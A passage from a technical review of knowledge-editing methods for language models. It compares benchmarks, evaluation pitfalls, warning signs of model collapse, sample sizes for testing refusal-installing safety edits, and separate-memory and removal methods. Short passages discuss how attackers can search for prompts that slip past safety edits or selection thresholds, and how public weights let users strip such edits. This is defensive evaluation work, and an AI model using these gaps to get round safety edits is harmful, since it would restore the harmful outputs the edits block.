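Under CounterFact's looser rule, a ruined model whose output no longer depends on the prompt can score about 50% on both efficacy and specificity. Llama 3 8B did so after the long MEMIT run (50.95% and 49.05%). Liu and colleagues found similar scores for two other editors on this model, with efficacies of 49.88% and 49.91% and specificities of 50.13% and 50.09%. Under ZsRE's stricter rule, both editors had an efficacy of zero.

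Each score needs its own tolerance, because combining the scores can make a ruined model look better than a healthy one. Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. This is about 50 for a model that answers at chance, but only 11.7 for the unedited Llama 3 8B, because that model correctly prefers the old answers. The mean can also stay fairly high despite a serious loss in one score. If efficacy and generalization were both 100%, it would stay above 60 until specificity fell to 33%.

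Dai and colleagues show how the looser rule can count a failed edit as a success. After an edit meant to make a model say that Honda created the Jeep Commander, the model might still write that "the American company Jeep" created it. The edit would pass if "Honda" had become more probable than the original answer at the point where the answer begins. For a safety edit, making a refusal more probable than one particular harmful answer is not enough, because the model could give a different harmful answer.

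The stricter rule can reject correct answers when it requires an exact match. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that exact matching rejects synonyms and differences in format. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports that when a grading model judged Llama 3 8B's answers to ZsRE questions to be right, only 0.5% of those answers matched the reference exactly.

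### Teacher forcing

Many papers test edits with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it predicts each later one. If the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model receives "Massachusetts" even if it would have begun differently, and the rest is then easy to guess. Under teacher forcing, Llama 3 8B predicted 40.6% of the reference tokens on the ZsRE questions it answered correctly and still predicted 37.6% on those it answered wrongly.

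Yang and colleagues separated the effect of teacher forcing from the effects of other unrealistic features of the usual test. They made single edits to Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from ordinary question-answering datasets. Each row of the table adds one change to the test in the row above.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
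| Task instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Model generates its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Language model grades the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs to a natural stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

For ROME and MEMIT, the last change caused the largest loss. The usual test cuts the output off at the target's length, but the edited models often continued with repetition or a false statement. One answered "April 1st" correctly and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Removing teacher forcing is therefore not enough to catch these errors. *HoReN* (2026), for example, lets the model generate its own tokens but still fixes the answer at the target's length.

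The gap also varies between methods, so subtracting a constant won't correct published scores. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, edited Llama 3.1 8B one fact at a time. On MQuAKE, a set of facts for testing multi-step reasoning, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without it, while the efficacy of their own gradient-based method fell only from 93.7% to 83.0%. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 88.2% to 53.8%.

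Testing with free generation requires a grader, and graders make mistakes. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its automatic grades with human judgments on 250 random cases and finds 96% agreement. That agreement is high enough to detect a drop from 90% to 60%, but too low to show that a failure rate is below 1%.

### Realistic streams of edits

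CounterFact's edits are false by design, and real updates may behave differently. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, which is built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions in eight time periods, with separate tests for rephrased questions, related facts that should stay the same, and questions that combine two edits. In another test, each question is rewritten in the voice of a character, such as a detective or a pirate.

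In Llama-2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, did not collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to the unedited model's level. Before any editing, the five models in the study could already answer about 18% of the questions, so an editor who doesn't measure this baseline could mistake those answers for surviving edits.

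Later methods last longer on WikiBigEdit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit with rescaled values still had 80.5% efficacy after 32,541 single edits. But ENCORE, the MEMIT extension, collapsed at about 25,000 edits, and a test that ended at 20,000 would not have shown the collapse. A successful run is therefore evidence only for the number of edits it covered.

### Early signs of failure

Full tests are slow, so an editor may want quicker checks to run after every write. Three are common, and each detects a different kind of damage.

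**Size of the weights.** Rapid growth in the weights is a good warning sign of collapse. In a run of 10,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues saw the norm of one edited matrix rise from 105.5 to 20,947. The editor can also check the size of each write before applying it. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a single ROME edit that raised perplexity about 50-fold had a write three orders of magnitude outside the normal range, while two harmless edits had writes of normal size. However, neighboring facts can be damaged even when the weights stay stable, as the loss of specificity under rescaled AlphaEdit showed.

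**Drift on preserved keys.** If Δ is the total change to a matrix since editing began and C is the key covariance, the average squared change in the preserved outputs is

tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. An editor can calculate this without running the model. A related check compares the edited model's next-token predictions with the original's. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* applies both kinds of check to batches of 2,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 3 8B, made with different preservation weights, λ.

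| λ | CounterFact specificity | Same top prediction, CounterFact | Same top prediction, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 29.4% |

The edits changed about a quarter of the top predictions on CounterFact and more than half on ZsRE at the usual λ of 15,000, but specificity hardly changed. Agreement between predictions fell steadily as drift on preserved keys rose. Both measures are therefore sensitive, but they don't establish how much drift a model can tolerate, since some changed predictions are harmless, such as "MIT" in place of the full name. An editor has to set the tolerance by comparing drift with fuller tests.

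**Loss on ordinary text.** Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Higher perplexity was associated with worse performance on all the general tests, and measuring it on 50 sentences was nearly as informative as using a larger sample.

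They also give an example in which specificity failed as a warning. One edit to GPT-2 XL left the answer to its specificity prompt correct but raised perplexity to 6,275. Accuracy on PIQA, a test with two choices per question, was 54.6%, close to chance. Another edit failed its specificity prompt, yet perplexity was 68 and PIQA accuracy was 70.8%.

Perplexity is less useful for detecting limited damage. Scores on two question-answering tests fell to chance while perplexity was still fairly low. Perplexity also hardly changed when Lin and colleagues' unlearning edits damaged neighboring facts. A sharp rise in perplexity is a reason to stop editing, but a steady value doesn't by itself justify continuing.

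### What to test for safety edits

Testing a safety edit requires at least three sets of prompts: the harmful requests the edit should stop, rephrased versions of them, and harmless requests that look similar. The rephrased set should include requests in other languages and requests that follow unrelated text. In tests by Dai and colleagues, even five tokens of preceding text lowered MEMIT's efficacy by 14 points in one model and 20 in another.

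The harmless set matters because a few words may trigger an edit regardless of the rest of the sentence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that after an edit of the form "X is Y", models also tend to complete "X is not" with Y. Similarly, an edit meant to block instructions for making a toxic gas might also block a question about how to avoid producing it while cleaning. Tests for a privacy edit should include public facts about the same person and questions about people with similar names. XSTest supplies general prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 8B's score on it fell sharply after about 5,000 factual edits. Edits that erase styles or characters from image models need the same check on similar styles and characters.

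Testers should classify each response as harmful, acceptable or broken. Without the broken category, meaningless repetition would count as safe, as it did for some of the detoxification edits that Dong and colleagues examined.

### How many trials a claim needs

If an edit fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure:

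p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. Testing 200 edits separately to this standard takes 60,000 trials. An edit that fails once needs 473 trials in total to support the same bound.

A smaller test supports a weaker claim. If 300 prompts drawn at random from all 200 edits produce no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 1%. But one edit that never works would raise the average by only 0.5 percentage points, and a test of this size would miss it 22% of the time.

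Running 300 trials on each of 200 edits, or 60,000 in all, can still miss bad edits. An edit with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so if all 200 edits had that failure rate, about ten would still pass. Being 95% confident that all 200 failure rates are below 1% requires each edit to pass 826 trials, or 165,200 altogether.

These calculations assume independent trials. Repeating one prompt 300 times gives no more information than running it once if the model always outputs its most probable token, and rewordings of one template tend to succeed or fail together. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Attackers search for prompts that work, so they can find failures much more often than random testing would.

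A grader that is wrong in 4% of cases would misjudge about 2,400 of 60,000 responses, so people should check every recorded failure and a random sample of the passes.

### A worked stopping decision

Suppose an editor plans 200 refusal edits and writes them in groups of 50. **All the figures in this example are invented.** After each group, the editor tests the model on the same 1,000 varied prompts so that the scores are comparable. Every percentage comes from these prompts, except those for all edits.

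| Edits | Harmful requests refused, all edits | Harmful requests refused, first 50 edits | First 50 edits, rephrased | Harmless look-alikes refused | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 8.00 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 2.1% | 8.03 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 8.06 |
| 150 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 3.6% | 8.11 |
| 200 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 6.9% | 8.19 |
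| Tolerance | at least 98% | at least 98% | at least 95% | at most 5% | at most 8.40 |

At 200 edits, two scores are outside their tolerances. The first 50 edits have weakened, and the model refuses too many harmless requests. The editor restores the copy saved at 150 edits and stops. Someone who watched only the perplexity and the average score across all edits would have continued, because both were still acceptable.

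Sampling error doesn't change the decision. At 150 edits, the model refused 36 of 1,000 harmless requests, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%, below the limit of 5%. At 200 edits, it refused 69, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 5.6%, above the limit.

The restored model is not ready for release. The test of the first 50 edits used only 20 direct prompts per edit, and even an edit that passes all 20 has an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate. The 12 failures at 150 edits could also all come from a single edit that failed 12 of its 20 prompts. The editor therefore looks at the failures edit by edit, then tests each of the 150 edits on 300 new prompts, or 45,000 trials in total. The prompts have to be new because the editor used the old ones to choose the stopping point.

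## What to do when a layer holds no more edits

In the worked example, the editor stopped at 150 refusals with 50 still to write. To continue, the editor can solve for the whole list again from the original weights, use more layers, move edits into a separate memory, or retrain the model. These options take different amounts of effort, and solving again doesn't increase the number of edits the layer can hold.

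### Solving again from the original weights

The easiest option is to restore the original matrices and write all the edits in one batch. This helps if the damage came from writing the edits in sequence and not from a full layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, used MEMIT to make 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-2 7B. Efficacy was 4% when they wrote the facts one after another and 69% with MEMIT's batch version, which also kept 62% of unrelated answers unchanged.

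The editor needs the original weights, the prompts and preferably the saved target values, because searching for targets took most of the time in MEMIT's 10,000-edit run on GPT-J. Targets from a batch can be reused because MEMIT computes them on the unedited model. With saved targets for a list of that size, adding an edit takes one new search and about an hour to write the edits into the weights, and dropping an edit takes no new search. Targets from a sequential run can't be reused this way.

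For safety edits, testing may well take more work than computing the edits. Re-solving the batch changes every edit's write, which would require repeating all 45,000 trials from the worked example. A reasonable compromise is to make urgent fixes sequentially and re-solve the batch on a schedule, dropping duplicate and outdated edits each time. If the re-solved batch fails the tests, the layer doesn't have enough room for the list of edits.

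### Spreading edits over more layers

MEMIT spreads a batch over several layers but gives every layer all the keys. *HiEdit* chooses different matrices for each edit. For Llama 3 8B, one small network uses an edit's gradients to select 6 of 12 feed-forward matrices, and a second network calculates the changes. The two networks together are about 2% of the model's size and must first be trained on thousands of example edits, so HiEdit is not a closed-form method.

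The table gives results for 8,000 single ZsRE edits and uses one type of editor network throughout. The paper's own comparison with random selection appears to mix two types, which exaggerates HiEdit's advantage in specificity.

| Matrices changed per edit | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Retention of the earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 36.6% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
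| All 12 | 80.1% | 78.7% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| 6 at random | 80.1% | 78.3% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| 6 chosen by HiEdit | 83.6% | 81.9% | 41.8% | 73.7% |

Random selection achieved almost half of HiEdit's gain in specificity and retention, so much of the benefit comes simply from changing fewer matrices.

The researchers continued to 20,000 edits. With earlier methods, scores on most of six general language tasks fell sharply after 5,000 edits. With HiEdit, most scores were still close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits and remained high at 20,000. CounterFact was much harder, and HiEdit's efficacy was only 31.7% after 8,000 edits when the new answer had to be the model's most probable one. BetaEdit, which doesn't choose layers for each edit, still had 73.2% efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits in the same model under a similar rule, so protecting past keys probably matters more than choosing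 layers.

HiEdit also did little to reduce the number of edits to the most heavily used layer. It selected layer 13 for more than 88% of 2,000 edits. At that rate, a run of 20,000 edits would put more than 17,600 into one matrix.

### Why twice the layers need not hold twice the edits

Suppose an editor changes L layers and the model simply adds up their outputs. The total correction for a prompt is

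Δ₁k₁ + Δ₂k₂ + … + Δ_L k_L

where each k is the prompt's key at one layer. This is the same as multiplying one wide matrix by one long key, made by joining the layers' keys end to end. If the keys at different layers are unrelated, the long keys can span Ld directions, and the limit for exact values is Ld. If every layer receives the same key, the sum is (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)k, and the limit is still d. Real layers fall somewhere in between.

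Crosstalk follows the same pattern. If all keys are equally long, a plain write to the wide matrix disturbs another prompt in proportion to the cosine between that prompt's key and the edited prompt's key, averaged across the layers. Accidental overlaps partly cancel, so averaging over five layers with unrelated overlaps reduces crosstalk to about 45% of its typical size at a single layer. But two prompts with a cosine of 0.5 at every layer still average 0.5. Related prompts are likely to overlap at many layers, since each layer only adds to the same hidden state.

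Dividing the edits among several layers, with each edit in only one, would leave fewer pairs in each matrix. But every prompt still passes through all the edited layers and picks up crosstalk from all the edits. Using more layers therefore helps most when edits fail because their matrix is full, and less when the model has started to refuse harmless requests.

### Storing edits in a separate memory

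A separate memory can avoid this crosstalk by staying inactive for prompts that don't need it. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) adds a list of entries beside one layer without changing the model's weights. Each entry has a key (the activation that the edited prompt produces), a value (a vector trained to make the model give the right answer) and a radius. If a new prompt's activation is within the nearest key's radius, that entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before.

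When a new edit falls close to an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens the entry's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Edits with the same answer can therefore share an entry. In one test, 1,000 ZsRE edits needed only 137 entries, while 1,392 corrections to biographies, each with its own text, needed 1,341. Edits that make the model refuse harmful prompts could also share entries if those prompts produce similar activations.

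WISE copies the output matrix W of one late layer and edits only the copy, W′. For a prompt with key k, it calculates the length of (W′ − W)k, which is how far the edits would move the output. The model uses the copy if this length is greater than the smallest one recorded for any edited prompt, and the original otherwise. Training makes the length large for edited prompts and small for unrelated ones. WISE also divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a random 20% of the copy's weights and merges the results. All the edits still end up in one matrix, which can also fill up.

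MEMOIR adds an empty matrix next to the original. For each edited prompt in Llama 3 8B, it works in four steps:

1. It averages the key over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average for unrelated prompts.
2. It finds the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries and moves their positions by a fixed shuffle. The resulting pattern is the edit's mask.
3. It trains only the matrix columns that the mask selects, and saves the mask.
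4. For a new prompt, it finds the saved mask with the greatest overlap. If the overlap is at least 40%, it adds the output of that edit's columns. Otherwise the new matrix stays off.

Two random masks of this size would share about 29% of their positions, so MEMOIR reduces overwriting without eliminating it. The masks take little space, about 27 megabytes for 15,000 edits.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, with ZsRE edits made one at a time. It calls efficacy "reliability".

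| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

GRACE stored nearly every edit, but the edits hardly carried over to rephrased questions. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the unedited model scored about 0.36 on such questions, and WISE ended only slightly higher. These results may understate what WISE can do, because the researchers cut its training on Llama 3 from 70 steps per edit to 30 to save time. MEMOIR did best overall, but it took about three hours per 1,000 edits on one A100 processor.

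With rescaled values, AlphaEdit still had 93.2% efficacy after 19,086 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, so its collapse without rescaling doesn't show that a separate memory can hold more edits than the original weights. Separate memories have a clearer advantage in leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

Questions unrelated to the edits are an easy test, though. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues also made 100 edits from RippleEdits and asked about other facts on the same subjects, which the edits should not have changed. MEMOIR scored 0.59, AlphaEdit 0.46, GRACE 0.10 and WISE 0.06. The researchers give no score for the unedited model, so we can compare the methods but can't tell how much damage each one did.

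### Deciding when a stored edit applies

An edit in a separate memory can fail even if its stored value is perfect, because the model may not select it. This explains GRACE's low generalization, and why GRACE stopped most email leaks when the prompt was the original 200 tokens but few when it was only the last 50.

MEMOIR's ablations show that generalization and unrelated answers depend on selecting which parts of the memory to use and when to use them. Replacing its masks with random ones fixed by the exact prompt still gave an efficacy of 0.95 after 1,000 edits, but generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.31. With the normal masks but the memory left on for every prompt, efficacy stayed at 0.94 and the score for unrelated answers fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

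Adapter selection can also get worse as edits accumulate. MELO, an earlier method, groups edits into clusters, each with its own LoRA adapter, and moves the cluster centers as new edits arrive. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that prompts activated the wrong adapter more often when the centers moved more frequently. Their method, SoLA, gives each edit a separate adapter and never changes the adapter or its key afterward. MACE also trains separate adapters but merges them into one matrix. Luo and colleagues tested SoLA only on small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

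A stricter selection rule reduces false matches but misses more real ones. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated memory. Half of the queries asked for facts that were not in the memory, and the rest were distorted versions of stored ones. If the memory had answered every query, 66% of its answers would have been wrong. With a threshold meant to keep errors below 5% of accepted queries, it answered 16.8% of 5,000 new queries and made no errors. But it could have answered about 34% correctly, so the threshold rejected about half of the queries it should have accepted.

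When the selection rule rejects a query that an edit should cover, the model answers from its original weights, so the answer is outdated if the edit was factual and harmful if it was a safety edit. An attacker can search for wording that the rule misses, so the threshold for serious harms should probably be loose, even if the model then refuses more harmless requests. A separate memory also offers little protection once the weights are public, because users can remove it as easily as an output filter. This method suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and needs to add or withdraw edits quickly.

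### Removing a single edit

An editor may need to withdraw one edit because it blocks a harmless request or because a rule has changed. TANSAR stores edits outside the language model as a plain sum of outer products and records each pair of vectors, so it can subtract any one edit exactly.

Subtraction doesn't work this well after sequential writes to shared weights. In the earlier example, the keys A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) had targets of 1 and −1. Suppose the editor stores both edits and then subtracts A's write, (1, 0).

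| How the editor stored the pairs | Matrix with both | Output for B | Matrix after removing A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 |
| One write after the other | (0.04, −1.28) | −1 | (−0.96, −1.28) | −1.6 |

The plain sum recalls B poorly while A is present, but gives exactly the right value once A is removed. In the sequential case, the write for B included a correction for A's crosstalk. The correction stays in the matrix after A is removed, so B's output overshoots. In a batch solution, the joint inverse makes each edit's contribution depend on all the other keys. Solving again without the edit is therefore the clean way to remove it from shared weights.

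Abdulla and colleagues prove that when a memory stores pairs as a plain sum, deleting one pair changes the other outputs only by removing the crosstalk that pair added. They tested 50 deletions from a memory of 1,024 correlated keys with 1,024 entries each. The other pairs' outputs changed by a median of 1.8%, and the output for the key most similar to the deleted one changed by 16% on average, but no remaining pair's top answer changed. In a memory of 20,000 pairs, deleting an edit took 16.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and adding one took 13.6 milliseconds.

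The drawback is that pairs stored as a plain sum interfere with one another. With about 3,450 stored pairs, reading the whole matrix gave the right answer to only 1.3% of multi-step questions. TANSAR reached 99.5% by first selecting a chain of relevant pairs and reading only those. It also excludes facts that an edit has replaced. Without that rule, 25.1% of answers contradicted the edits. An ordinary list of pairs with a sharp similarity search answered every question correctly once the researchers deleted the replaced facts, so keeping track of which facts have been replaced seems to matter more than the matrix. These were simulations, and Abdulla and colleagues have not tested TANSAR at scale inside a large language model.

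Deleting an edit is simpler in SoLA than in GRACE or MEMOIR because each SoLA edit has its own adapter. Removing an entry from GRACE also removes every other edit that shares it. Deleting an edit's mask from MEMOIR would stop the model from selecting that edit, but its changes would remain in columns that other edits use.

Removal is hardest when only the edited weights are available. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them without the original weights or a list of the other 50. Their method weakens selected entries in the strongest singular directions of the edited weight matrix. They also tried an alternative, using AlphaEdit to write back an estimate of the original predictions. The table shows how often the model's next-token prediction matched the intended one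 for CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B.

| Original editing method | How the researchers reversed 50 edits | Reversed edits matching the original model | Other edits unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | Weakening | 76% | 84% |
| | Writing back | 76% | 91% |
| MEMIT, several layers | Weakening | 59% | 55% |
| | Writing back | 59% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit, several layers | Weakening | 50% | 57% |
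| | Writing back | 51% | 79% |

Reversing one edit at a time did much less damage. When the researchers wrote a single prediction back into the model edited with AlphaEdit, 97% of the other edits stayed the same. Even so, reversal is a poor substitute for a saved copy of the original matrices.

### Retraining instead of editing

Retraining can change the whole model, so it isn't limited by how many edits a few matrices can hold, but it can damage other abilities. Hartvigsen and colleagues periodically retrained a small question-answering model on all its earlier edits. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, the model scored 0.99 on the edits, but its score on its original task had fallen from 0.72 to 0.27. With GRACE, it scored 0.96 on the edits and 0.69 on the original task. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, retraining took an average of 23.4 seconds per edit, compared with 0.13 seconds for GRACE.

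This retraining used only the edits, so some forgetting was likely. A safer run would mix the edits with ordinary text and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. It would still cost far less than training from scratch, which Hartvigsen and colleagues put at over $2.4 million for LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. They suggest using edits as quick fixes between larger rounds of retraining.

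That division of work suits safety edits. A leaked telephone number or a newly discovered jailbreak needs a quick, specific fix. A broad rule needs many keys, so it is better left to the next training round. Testing the retrained model without the old edits then shows which ones it still needs. Retraining also changes the model's activations, so saved keys, masks and targets no longer fit, and the editor has to recompute any remaining edits from their prompts.
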